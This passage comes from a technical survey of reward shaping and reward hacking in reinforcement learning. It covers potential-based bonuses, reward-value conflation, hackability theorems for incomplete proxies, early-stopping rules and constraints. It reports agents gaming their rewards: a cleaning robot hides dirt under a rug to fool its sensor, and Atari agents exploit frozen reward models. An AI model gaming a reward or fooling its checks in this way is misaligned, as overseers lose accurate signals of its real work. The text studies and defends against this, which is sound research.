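The theorem also establishes that the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is necessary. For any other bonus, there is some environment and some original reward for which every policy that is optimal with the bonus is suboptimal without it. Such a bonus can still be harmless in a particular problem, as points for circling were in the first boat problem when γ was below 0.9. But a designer who knows nothing about the environment has no guarantee that it will be.

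Designers usually know something about the environment, for instance that a robot on a grid cannot jump between distant squares. Jenner and colleagues proved that even with such partial knowledge, potential-based bonuses are the only ones that preserve the optimal policies in every environment the designer has not ruled out. The result requires that those environments include ones where the agent can choose between the possible next states.

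DeepMind (2020) describes the points in CoastRunners as a shaping reward that was not potential-based. But in the original experiment the points were the whole reward, with no separate reward for finishing. Making them a potential-based bonus would have removed the incentive to circle, but it would also have left the boat with no reason to finish, because every policy would have had the same value. The theorem guarantees that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies of the original reward, whether that reward is good or bad.

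In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) describes a simulated cleaning robot whose reward came from a sensor that could not tell removed dirt from dirt under a rug. A potential-based bonus also guided the robot towards the dirt. The robot learned to cover the dirt and reached a nearly perfect sensor score without taking any to the bin.

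Later researchers extended the theorem to potentials that also depend on the action or the time step, but these extensions are easier to get wrong. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts that a 2015 method for converting any bonus into a potential-based one was shown in 2022 to sometimes change the optimal policy. The critics proposed shrinking the bonuses to zero by the end of training instead.

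### A small reward for the means

A slightly wrong bonus can do more than slight damage. If a designer adds a small reward for states that usually lead to success, the agent may not learn to do the task as a person would. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states: a common state, a means and a goal.

A roofing firm illustrates their abstract version. On most days the firm waits for an enquiry and earns nothing. When an enquiry comes, it spends a day on an estimate, at a cost of 1. The next day it can do the job, earn 20 and go back to waiting, or it can keep working on the estimate for as long as it likes. The measure of success is the long-run average reward per day, without discounting.

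Suppose the chance of an enquiry is 0.01 a day. For a firm that does every job, each cycle then takes about 102 days, with 100 spent waiting, one on the estimate and one on the job. Each cycle earns 20 − 1 = 19, so the average is 19/102, or about 0.19 a day.

Now suppose a proxy gives a reward of 1, instead of −1, for each day spent on an estimate. This is only a twentieth of the reward for the job. Under the proxy, the full cycle earns an average of 21/102, about 0.21, but a firm that works on its first estimate forever earns 1 every day. The best policy for the proxy therefore never does a job, and its true average reward is −1, the lowest of any policy.

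The same proxy is harmless when enquiries are more frequent. If the chance of an enquiry is 1/15 a day, the cycle takes 17 days and the proxy average for doing the jobs is 21/17, which is more than 1.

| Chance of an enquiry | Policy | Proxy average | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Do every job | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 0.01 | Stay on the estimate | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1/15 | Do every job | 1.24 | 1.12 |
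| 1/15 | Stay on the estimate | 1.00 | −1.00 |

The switch happens at a chance of 1/19. At a chance of 0.01, any reward above 20/101 (about 0.2) for a day of estimating is enough to stop the work.

An estimate is worth something only because a job follows it, and the proxy pays for it as if it were worth something in itself. Marklund and colleagues say that such a proxy conflates reward with value. In their definition, V⋆(s) is the relative value of a state: the total amount by which the rewards from s onwards, under the best policy, exceed the best long-run average. A proxy r̂ conflates the two if, after multiplying it by a positive constant and adding another constant,

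r̂(s) = (1 − β) r(s) + β V⋆(s),

where r is the true reward and β, the degree of conflation, is above 0 and at most 1. The two constants make no difference to which policy is best.

With a chance of 0.01, the relative values of the estimating state and the job are 18.6 and 19.8 higher than that of waiting. The two are close because the job is certain to follow the estimate, so adding even a small share of V⋆ raises the reward for estimating a lot. The proxy reward of 1 corresponds to a β of about 0.10, which is above the threshold of about 0.06 at which the work stops. At a chance of 1/15, the threshold is about 0.13 and the same proxy has a β of 0.11, so it is only just harmless.

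Marklund and colleagues proved that for any positive degree of conflation β, however small, the best policy for the proxy stays at the means forever if the goal's reward is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough.

The polytope of achievable occupancies from the garden example helps to explain this. For the roofing firm, an occupancy is the share of days spent in each state, and the polytope is a triangle whose corners are the policies "always wait", "always estimate" and "do every job". Even "do every job" spends only one day in 102 on a job, so the triangle is very flat. A slight change in the reward's direction is therefore enough to move the optimum to another corner.

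The environment is so sensitive because states with high reward are hard to revisit, and because the agent can stay in another state that has high value but low reward. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a system trained to treat obsessive compulsive disorder could have both features. Patients in such therapy practise resisting a compulsion, perhaps for a minute at first and later for longer. A reward learned from therapists' transcripts would probably credit the short exercises, and a cured patient stops coming, so the policy with the highest reward might repeat short exercises forever. A provider would presumably notice and correct this, but the system might then settle on another intermediate step.

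The therapist is hypothetical, and the theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state problem. Marklund and colleagues also think their definition is probably too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact blend of reward and value. They leave a more general theorem to future work.

### Changes in value and levels of value

Ng and colleagues' theorem allows a bonus built from V⋆ that rewards changes in value. But when V⋆ itself is the reward, the roofing firm is rewarded for the level of value and stops working.

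Suppose the firm earns the true reward plus the change in V⋆ each day. When the chance is 0.01, this change adds 18.6 when the firm starts an estimate, adds 1.2 when it moves on to the job and subtracts 19.8 when it goes back to waiting, which totals zero over a cycle. Another day on the estimate brings no bonus and still costs 1, so doing the jobs remains the best policy.

If the reward is instead the level of V⋆, with waiting counted as 0, each day on an estimate gives a reward of 18.6. Doing the jobs gives an average of (18.6 + 19.8)/102, or about 0.38 a day. This is nearly fifty times less, so a firm maximizing its reward would not do the jobs.

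The same distinction explains a 2024 result by Knox and colleagues, which Marklund and colleagues cite, that using the exact advantage as the reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The advantage of an action is Q⋆(s, a) − V⋆(s), which is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. Since Q⋆(s, a) is the true reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state, the advantage is the true reward plus a potential-based bonus with Φ = V⋆.

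The exact advantage is never positive, so an agent can't accumulate reward by going around a loop. An approximation can be slightly too high in places, so this is no longer guaranteed. Knox and colleagues found that agents trained on learned approximations did poorly in a set of tasks with a definite end.

### How people's choices turn value into reward

Payments for progress can also get into a reward function without anyone deciding to put them there. A common way to learn a reward is to show people pairs of short clips of behaviour and ask which they prefer, and developers train language models on similar comparisons. The standard model assumes that people add up the reward within each clip and usually choose the higher total:

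P(A over B) = σ(total reward in A − total reward in B),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the difference into a probability. The learner picks the reward function that makes the observed choices most likely.

People also consider what comes after the clip. A chess player who likes a clip of White capturing the queen probably likes it because White will now win. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second, but her choice alone does not show which case applies.

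Suppose people score a clip by the reward in it plus the value V of the state where it ends. Take two one-step clips that start in the same state and end in states x and y. The reward in the starting state is the same for both, so the person's choice depends only on V(x) − V(y). In the standard model, the choice depends on r̂(x) − r̂(y), where r̂ is the learned reward. With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, fitting the model makes these two differences equal for every pair of states, so r̂ equals V plus a constant, as Marklund and colleagues proved.

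This is the extreme case of conflation, with β = 1. In the roofing example with a chance of 0.01, it leads to endless estimates whenever a job pays more than about 1.01, roughly the cost of one estimate. At a chance of 1/15, the threshold is about 1.08, so frequent enquiries no longer help. Longer clips contain more actual reward, so the standard method learns a mixture of reward and value from them.

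### Stuck on a ladder in Montezuma's Revenge

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine Atari games without giving them the score. An annotator compared up to 6,800 pairs of clips per game, each clip about 1.7 seconds long, and a neural network learned a reward from these comparisons. The annotator was a person in some runs, but in most it was a program that judged clips by the game's own reward.

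One of the games was Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level. In one test, Ibarz and colleagues froze a reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The learned reward rose during training while the game score collapsed. The same thing happened in Hero and Private Eye.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in the published version of their paper, interpret a video of this agent as a case of conflation. The learned reward is high as the agent climbs the ladder, and the agent then stays on the top rung. It can return to that rung any number of times, whereas completing the level ends the game. In Private Eye, the agent should jump up to a window to catch the suspect, but it keeps pacing back and forth underneath, for which it also receives learned reward.

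Human anticipation is a plausible cause of the problem, but it is not clear that it was the actual one. The frozen models came from the best of several runs, and Ibarz and colleagues had only one run per game with a human annotator, so the labels probably came from the program, which only compared the points in two clips. The reward for the ladder may instead have come from expert demonstrations. In some runs, automatic labels marked any clip from a demonstration as better than a clip from the agent's early play, and an expert climbs the ladder. The reward may also have been an ordinary error in a network trained on a few thousand comparisons.

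The runs with human annotators are better evidence that people reward promising behaviour. The annotators were instructed to judge only the outcome visible in the clip, but they preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent kept repeating fruitless movements instead of exploring.

In Montezuma's Revenge, human labels did clearly worse than the program's, partly because people penalised deaths, which the score ignores, and partly because the game is very sensitive to labelling errors. In Beamrider, human labels did better, probably because the annotator's informal shaping happened to help.

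Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting reward hacking only with frozen reward models. When the annotator kept comparing new clips during training, exploits soon appeared in the clips and the annotator gave them low marks. This is somewhat reassuring for games that an annotator can judge in under two seconds, but it requires an annotator throughout training.

### Learning reward and value separately

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose changing the model of how people choose. Their model scores a clip by its bootstrapped return, the reward within the clip plus the value of its last state:

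score = r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T).

The learner fits both r and V to the same comparisons. V accounts for what people expect to happen next, and the agent then optimises r alone.

V does not have to be correct. Suppose a person wants a robot to reach treasure quickly and is comparing two clips, one with a single step left and the other with two steps right. If each step has a reward of -1, the standard model predicts that the person will prefer the left. Someone who thinks the left is a dead end will prefer the right, while someone who wrongly believes that leaving the grid on one side leads back in on the other may prefer the left. Both have the same goal, and a learner with a separate V can attribute their disagreement to their beliefs.

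Marklund and Van Roy prove that the method recovers the right goals under two conditions. First, some reward function must represent the person's preferences over complete futures. Second, the person must prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following from it. Under these conditions, at least one pair of functions r and V matches the person's preferences between clips, and in every such pair, r ranks complete futures as the person does.

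They tested the method on a grid of 25 squares with two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner. One understood the walls correctly, while the other thought the robot could pass through them and come out on the opposite side. The two made different choices, but the method recovered the same reward from both. Reducing the typical error to a tenth of the range of the rewards took roughly 15,000 comparisons, more than twice as many as Ibarz and colleagues used for an entire Atari game.

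Larger differences in value slowed learning even more, because they mask the differences in reward. Comparing clips that end in the same state avoids this, since V is then the same for both and cancels. An annotator would in effect be comparing two ways of reaching that state. In the experiment, using such pairs sped up learning, most of all where value differences were large.

The model also works if people judge clips only by the reward in them, because V can be zero everywhere. It can fail if people judge by advantage and have false beliefs about the environment. The simulated people chose exactly as the model assumes, so the experiment does not show how well the model describes real people.

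The proof also assumes that, in the future the person imagines, the effects of a clip eventually wear off, so it doesn't cover a comparison in which the robot breaks a vase that would otherwise have stayed whole. Marklund and colleagues doubt that any method can separate means from ends perfectly. For the roofing firm with rare enquiries, a method would have to keep the share of value in the learned reward below about 6 per cent.

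## A cleaning robot with three rooms: which incomplete rewards are safe to optimise

A designer who cannot write down everything that matters may use an incomplete reward and hope that a robot that scores higher on it will never do worse overall. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) worked out when that hope is justified. Their example is a household robot that can clean any combination of three rooms: the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. Its return is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans. It has eight deterministic policies, from cleaning nothing to cleaning all three rooms.

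### Leaving out a room, or rounding off its value

Suppose the owner cares equally about all three rooms, so the true rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen are (1, 1, 1). A proxy that leaves out the kitchen, (1, 1, 0), is safe. If it ranks one set of rooms above another, the first set must contain at least one more room than the second, not counting the kitchen. The kitchen can make up for only one room, so the true reward may rank the two sets equally but never reverses their order.

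The proxy (1, 0, 0) is unsafe because it ranks cleaning the attic alone (1) above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (0), when the true values are 1 and 2. By the same reasoning, a safe proxy for a house with ten equally important rooms can leave out only one.

A designer may also include every room but ignore differences in their value. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for each room, while the true rewards are 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen. Any one room is truly worth at most 2, any two are worth at least 2.5, and all three are worth 4.5, so cleaning more rooms is better by both measures. The proxy stops being safe once the kitchen is worth more than 2.5, the combined value of the attic and bedroom. If the kitchen is worth 3, for example, cleaning it alone is better than cleaning the other two rooms, but the proxy gives 1 for the kitchen and 2 for the other two together.

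Roughly, a designer can omit details as long as the omitted details together matter no more than any single detail that remains. Skalse and colleagues found no simpler test for this robot than comparing every pair of sets of rooms.

### Hackable pairs and simplifications

In their definition, two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

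V₁(π) < V₁(π′) and V₂(π) > V₂(π′),

where V₁ and V₂ are the values under the two rewards. Otherwise the pair is unhackable. A tie under either reward does not count as a reversal.

An unhackable proxy can still lead to a loss. With the proxy (1, 1, 0), a robot that cleans the attic and bedroom and then stops gets the highest possible proxy value, but its regret is 1 because the kitchen is still dirty. A hackable proxy can also be harmless. With the proxy (1, 1, 1) and true rewards (1, 1.5, 3), cleaning the whole house is the best policy under both rewards. The proxy ranks the two smaller rooms above the kitchen, while the true reward ranks them below it, but this matters only if the robot can't clean the whole house. For example, if the battery lasts long enough for only the kitchen or the two smaller rooms, the robot will choose the smaller rooms and collect a true reward of 2.5 instead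 of 3.

Skalse and colleagues also define a stricter relation, called simplification. A proxy simplifies the true reward if it reverses no preference, keeps every tie and turns at least one strict preference into a tie. The proxy (1, 1, 1) simplifies (1, 1.5, 2), because it gives the same value to cleaning any single room and the true reward has no ties to break. The proxy (1, 1, 0) is not a simplification of (1, 1, 1), because it breaks the tie between the attic and the kitchen by ranking the attic higher.

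### No safe proxy over all stochastic policies

Both safe examples stop being safe if the robot can act at random. When all rooms are truly worth 1, the proxy (1, 1, 0) ranks cleaning the attic half the time above always cleaning the kitchen, with proxy values of 0.5 and 0, but the true values are 0.5 and 1. The rounded proxy ranks always cleaning the attic above cleaning the kitchen 90% of the time, with proxy values of 1 and 0.9, but the true values are 1 and 1.8.

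Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in every environment. Over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy and the true reward are unhackable only if they are equivalent (they rank all policies identically) or one of them is trivial (it gives every policy the same value).

The proof relies on value being linear in the occupancy measure. For the cleaning robot, the occupancies are the probabilities of cleaning each room. The eight deterministic policies are the corners of a cube, and the stochastic policies fill the rest. The policy at the centre cleans each room with probability 0.5. Lowering the attic's probability by 0.1 and raising the kitchen's by 0.2 reduces the value under the proxy (1, 1, 0) by 0.1 but increases the true value by 0.1.

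The general argument has the same form:

1. Take a policy that gives every action some chance. Small changes to it can move its occupancy in any direction within the space of achievable occupancies.
2. Because value is linear, the occupancies with the same proxy value as this policy form a flat sheet through its point. Those with the same true value form another.
3. If the two sheets cross, there is a wedge between them where the proxy value is higher and the true value is lower. Any policy in the wedge forms a reversed pair with the original policy.
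4. In an unhackable pair, then, the two sheets must coincide, and both values must rise on the same side.
5. Two linear functions with this property rank all points in the same order, including points far from the starting policy. The rewards are therefore equivalent.

The problem remains even if we consider only policies that already do well on the proxy, which is where a competent learner will end up. The argument applies to any set of policies that contains a small region with some volume, and the set of near-optimal policies does. With the proxy (1, 1, 0), cleaning only the attic and bedroom has a higher proxy value (2 versus 1.95) but a lower true value (2 versus 2.95) than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen always and the attic 95% of the time. Considering only nearly deterministic policies does not help either.

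### The exception for finite sets of policies

The theorem does not apply to a finite set of policies, because such a set has no volume. Skalse and colleagues proved that for a finite set, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. Such a proxy can be found by gradually changing the true reward into its negative. Two policies must tie before they can swap places, so the reward at which the first tie appears has not reversed any pair, but it no longer ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does.

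*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding the condition that the policies' occupancies must not all lie on one line. If they do, every tie appears at the same moment and the resulting reward is trivial. The delivery robot with two routes is an example, because two points always lie on a line. A proxy can only rank the path higher than, lower than or equal to the flowerbed, so it is either equivalent to the true reward, the reverse of it, or trivial.

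Adding a third option, staying at the gate, makes an intermediate proxy possible. The true returns were 7 for the path, 4 for the flowerbed and 0 for the gate. A proxy that scores both routes equally and the gate lower never ranks a worse option above a better one, but a robot that optimises it may still cross the flowerbed.

The exception applies to a robot that uses only deterministic policies. It is less useful for the many training methods that gradually adjust action probabilities, because these can produce any stochastic policy during training.

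*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also proves the main theorem for a robot whose reward is right but whose world model is wrong. Over all stochastic policies, the wrong model ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true model, unless it ranks all policies correctly or one of the two models gives them all the same value. No comparable guarantee holds for finite sets of policies when the world model, rather than the reward, is wrong.

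### Does one possible reversal matter?

Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict", because a proxy is hackable if it reverses the true reward's ranking of even one pair of policies, however unlikely an agent is to come across them. For example, a policy that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty would rank low on a dishwashing reward and high on almost anyone's true reward. This makes the dishwashing reward hackable, even though a robot learning to wash dishes will not discover a solution to climate change.

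"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" defends the definition by arguing that nobody can yet predict which policies a training run will pass through. Simple policies with low proxy value and high true value are a more realistic worry than the climate example. An agent may find such a policy early in training, which leads its designers to trust the proxy, and then abandon that policy as the proxy value rises.

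One alternative is to count only reversals above a certain size. If every reward in the proxy is within e of the true reward, every policy's proxy value is within e/(1 − γ) of its true value, so switching to a policy with a higher proxy value can lower the true value by at most 2e/(1 − γ). With e = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that is a loss of at most 2, where rewards between 0 and 1 can add up to 100. For errors in the world model, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a bound that grows roughly with the square of 1/(1 − γ), so long-range planning magnifies model errors faster than reward errors. The bound for rewards is little help when the proxy leaves something out, because e is then as large as the missing reward.

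Skalse and colleagues also suggest weighting each reversal by the chance that it will come up during training, which requires a theory of how training proceeds. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that a later definition, based on correlation with the true reward, is less strict.

The theorem therefore shows that no one can certify an incomplete reward as safe for every optimiser. It does not show how often optimisation will go wrong or how much harm that will do. Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before deploying it, and this advice holds however large the risk is.

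### The angle between two rewards

In the geometric picture from the garden example, achievable occupancies form a polytope and each reward function is a direction. Karwowski and colleagues measure how wrong a proxy is by the angle between its direction and that of the true reward. They measure it within the polytope's own space, which removes any part of a reward that adds the same amount to every policy's value. Potential-based bonuses add only such a constant, so they don't change the angle. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically. By the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, at any other angle the two rewards can rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, but a small angle is much less likely than a large one to cause trouble in practice.

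To see why, suppose the cleaning robot's battery lasts for one room a day. Each day the robot cleans the attic, cleans the kitchen or stays on its charger. The true reward is 1 for the attic and 2 for the kitchen, but the proxy reward swaps these values. The three deterministic policies are the corners of an equilateral triangle, with the random policy at its centre, and the angle between the two rewards is 60°.

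An optimiser that always takes the steepest route up the proxy starts by replacing days on the charger with days in the attic. When no charger days are left, it has reached an edge of the triangle. It then has to turn and move along the edge, replacing kitchen days with attic days.

| Stage | Attic | Kitchen | Charger | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
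| Reaches the edge | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| End | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Inside the triangle, the optimiser moves in the proxy's direction, and the true value rises whenever the angle between the two rewards is below 90°. Once the optimiser reaches an edge, it can follow only the component of that direction along the edge, and this movement may lower the true value.

Whether the true value falls depends on the angle between the true reward and the one being optimised. If we start with the true reward and gradually turn it in favour of the attic, the optimiser still ends at the kitchen until the angle reaches 30°, where the two rooms tie. Just beyond 30°, it ends at the attic instead, and the true value of the final policy drops from 2 to 1.

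Larger polytopes have many faces, so the optimiser may have to turn many times. After each turn, it gains less proxy value for the distance it moves, and its path points further from the proxy's direction. Karwowski and colleagues say this is why true value becomes more likely to fall as optimisation continues.

Their finding that the true value rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases is based on 30,400 data points, from environments that included grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random transition tables with up to 512 states. In a follow-up on random transition tables, the falls were larger at wider angles, as expected from the geometry, but the angle explained only about 8% of the variation in their size. The shape of the polytope also matters, and a designer can rarely inspect it. The number of states made no clear difference.

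### Stopping before the turn

If the true value falls only after a turn, one remedy is to stop optimising in time. Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for this that requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop at the current policy when, for the next one,

(gain in proxy value) / (distance between the two occupancies) < sin θ × (length of the proxy),

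where the proxy's length, like the angle, is measured within the polytope's space. They proved that below this rate, some reward within θ of the proxy ranks the current policy above the next one. At or above it, no such reward does.

In the battery example, the proxy's length is about 1.41. The robot gains 1.41 of proxy reward per unit of distance on the way to the edge and 0.71, half the proxy's length, along it. Since sin 30° is one half, the rule stops the robot at the edge whenever θ is above 30°. If the designer correctly allows for an angle of 60°, the robot stops there, with a true value of 1.33. If the designer assumes that the proxy is within 20° of the true reward, the robot continues to the attic, where the true value is 1.

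In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true value but gave up some of the true reward. The average loss was about 10% on random transition tables, 20% on branching trees, 30% on ordinary grids and 44% on grids with a cliff. On the random tables, the median loss was only about 0.1%, so a minority of runs accounted for most of the loss.

The rule can yield less reward than optimising further would, because it stops as soon as any reward within θ would fall, even if most of the others would go on rising. If the proxy in the battery example had been right, stopping at the edge would have given 1.67 when 2 was available.

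The experimenters could calculate the angle between the two rewards because they had chosen both, but a designer has to estimate it. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the amount of data behind a learned reward, or from a sample of expert judgements. If the estimate, θ, is too small, the result can be as bad as with no rule. Occupancies also take a lot of computation to estimate in large environments.

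Karwowski and colleagues describe a procedure for optimising past the stopping point. Whenever the rule would stop, the procedure obtains a more accurate proxy and continues. They proved that it reaches the best policy for the true reward if the successive proxies keep getting closer to that reward, but they have not tested it on a real task.

### Constraints on what the robot may do

A designer can also restrict the policies instead of limiting the optimisation. A constrained MDP adds a cost function c(s, a) and a limit d, and the agent solves

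maximise Σ η(s, a) R(s, a) subject to Σ η(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d.

There may be several costs, each with its own limit. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, argues that most problems are easiest to specify with more than one objective. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that penalties in the reward rarely guarantee safety, and the courier firm's crash penalty had the same problem.

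Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) note in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that expected cost, like value, is linear in the occupancy measure. A constraint on expected cost therefore removes the part of the polytope on one side of a hyperplane. If the owner in the battery example limits the robot to the attic for at most half of all days, the robot divides its time equally between the attic and the kitchen, and the true value is 1.5 instead of 1.

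A limit on expected cost still permits rare disasters, as long as the average stays low. Liu and colleagues call such a limit a soft constraint. A hard constraint requires every run to keep its cost at the minimum.

The theorem of Skalse and colleagues still applies when constraints rule out some policies. As long as the remaining part of the polytope has some volume, any proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward can still rank two of the remaining policies in the wrong order. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the practical point that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a bad reward.

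Osei tried the approach on the simulated robot that hid dirt under a rug. The robot had 40 steps to clean a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty, and a sensor counted the cells that looked clean. The robot could make a cell look clean by hiding the dirt or by picking it up and never taking it to the bin. Osei set a penalty of 1 for each use of the rug and 1 for still holding dirt at the end, then subtracted twice the total from the training reward.

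| Final policy | Sensor score | Pieces delivered | Pieces covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reward only | 23 | 0 | 2 |
| With the cost | 23 | 2 | 0 |

Both robots had the same sensor score, so only someone who checked the bin would have seen a difference. The second robot covered nothing but still had a cost of 1, so it must have finished the run holding a piece of dirt. But Osei describes its policy as free of both tricks. The first robot's figures don't quite agree either, because a score of 23 implies that three pieces were out of sight and the cost calculation includes only two.

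The comparison is also weak evidence for constraints in particular. Osei used a fixed penalty instead of a strict limit, and tested only one layout. The second robot trained for 800 episodes and the first for 500, and half of each batch of the second robot's training data came from demonstrations of genuine cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations in memory, and the robot's deliveries fell back towards the first robot's level. The penalty alone was evidently not enough for it to learn the longer task of carrying dirt to the bin.

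Osei's more interesting result is an exact identity. Any dirt that disappears from the sensor's view has gone into the bin, gone under a rug or stayed with the robot. Over a whole run, therefore,

gain in sensor score = deliveries + cost.

A strict limit of K on the cost would guarantee that the number of deliveries never falls more than K short of the gain in sensor score. Osei has proved this but not yet tested it on a trained robot.

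The identity also shows the main objection to constraints, which is that someone has to specify them. Subtracting the cost once from the gain in sensor score leaves exactly the number of deliveries, which is the true reward. Osei could write this cost because the grid allowed only two tricks and both were known. A designer who can list every way of cheating has in effect already completed the reward. If the list misses one, the constraint is incomplete as well as the reward.

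Some constraints are easier to write than a full reward because they only have to exclude certain policies, not rank the rest. Others are hard to state. Liu and colleagues give the example of the safe distance between cars merging on a motorway, which changes with speed, traffic and weather.

Some methods learn constraints from expert behaviour. In a simple version, a program plans the shortest route across a grid and compares it with the expert's route. It marks the squares the expert avoided as forbidden, plans again, and repeats until the two routes match. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) learns both the cost function and its limit from people's preferences.

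A learned constraint can be wrong in the same ways as a learned reward. Many combinations of reward and constraint also fit the same demonstrations. For example, an expert who walks around a flowerbed may be obeying a rule or may prefer the path. Most methods in the survey deal with this ambiguity by assuming that the reward is known.

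## A recommender that optimises two of four values: how large the loss can become

The theorem of Skalse and colleagues shows that almost any incomplete reward ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, but it does not measure how much an optimiser could lose as a result. The loss is easy to calculate in a simple model of a content recommender.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a hypothetical system that ranks posts for users. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four. User attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, while well-being is extremely hard. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality.

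Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the platform starts with a chronological feed, which scores low on the two rewarded attributes and high on the other two. If the optimiser treats each pair evenly, the platform passes through these states:

| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
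| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Each extra unit of revenue reduces diversity by more as optimisation proceeds. At the start, the reduction is about a seventh of a unit, but by the fifth row it is about seven units. The last 0.14 gain in proxy utility lowers true utility by 1.86.

Rewarding a different pair would not help, because every pair leads to a final utility of 14.1. But a badly run platform that started at 3 on every attribute, with a utility of 12, would end up better off.

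### When any incomplete proxy becomes arbitrarily costly

A fall from 16 to 14.1 is not disastrous, but the loss can be much larger. As long as diversity is above its lowest possible value, the optimiser can reduce it slightly and use the freed attention to raise revenue. It therefore stops only when every attribute left out of the reward has reached its minimum, so the size of the loss depends on how low those minimums are.

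In the recommender, lower floors would change nothing. Squaring makes a diversity of −5 use as much of the budget as +5, so the optimiser would still stop at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's general theorem assumes that lowering an attribute always frees some resources. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy counts only happiness. If beauty cannot fall below 0, happiness and utility are both 4.25 at the proxy optimum. With a floor of −10, happiness rises to 4.32 and utility drops to −5.7. With a floor of −100, happiness is still 4.32 and utility is about −96.

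The theorem identifies the problems in which this happens with every incomplete proxy. Its condition is that, for every utility level u, the set of states that respect the resource limit and have utility of at least u is compact, meaning that it includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity. In plain words, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction eventually either runs out of resources or makes things worse than u. The condition ignores the floors. It holds if and only if, for every incomplete proxy, every unmentioned attribute and every u, optimisation drives utility to u or below once that attribute's floor is low enough. (The proxy has to be continuous and increase with each attribute it counts.)

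One direction of the proof assumes that the set of states with utility of at least u is compact, so one of them has the highest proxy value in the set. From that state, the optimiser can give up some of an attribute the proxy omits to gain a little of one it includes, which raises the proxy value. The new state must therefore lie outside the set, and an optimiser that keeps improving the proxy will leave the set for good.

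Neth also describes a case where the condition fails. The resource limit is x + y ≤ 5 and true utility is x + 2y, so giving up a unit of x always frees enough resources for a unit of y, which is worth twice as much. A proxy that counts only y is then safe however far the optimiser goes, but one that counts only x is still harmful. Compactness usually comes from diminishing returns or from each further unit using more resources, either of which eventually makes any trade a bad one.

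Neth objects to using this condition as a general account of proxy failure for two reasons. First, the condition does not guarantee any loss when the floors are high, as the badly run platform shows. Second, it excludes every utility function with a lower limit, because all feasible states then have utility above some level, and the set of those states stretches to infinity. Yet proxy failure does not require unlimited harm. If we rescale the utility of happiness and beauty to lie between 0 and 1, without changing the order of states, the optimiser ends in the same bad state. Neth prefers to ask whether the best feasible states keep some of the attributes the proxy omits above their floors. In the recommender they do, since the best state has 5 of every attribute.

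### Counting all four attributes with the wrong weights

Optimising a proxy that includes every attribute can still lead to low true utility. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies that increase with everything people care about but trade the attributes off differently from true utility. The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. When the feasible states are bounded, optimising some proxy of this kind lowers true utility to a level η or below if and only if some state on the frontier has true utility of η or less.

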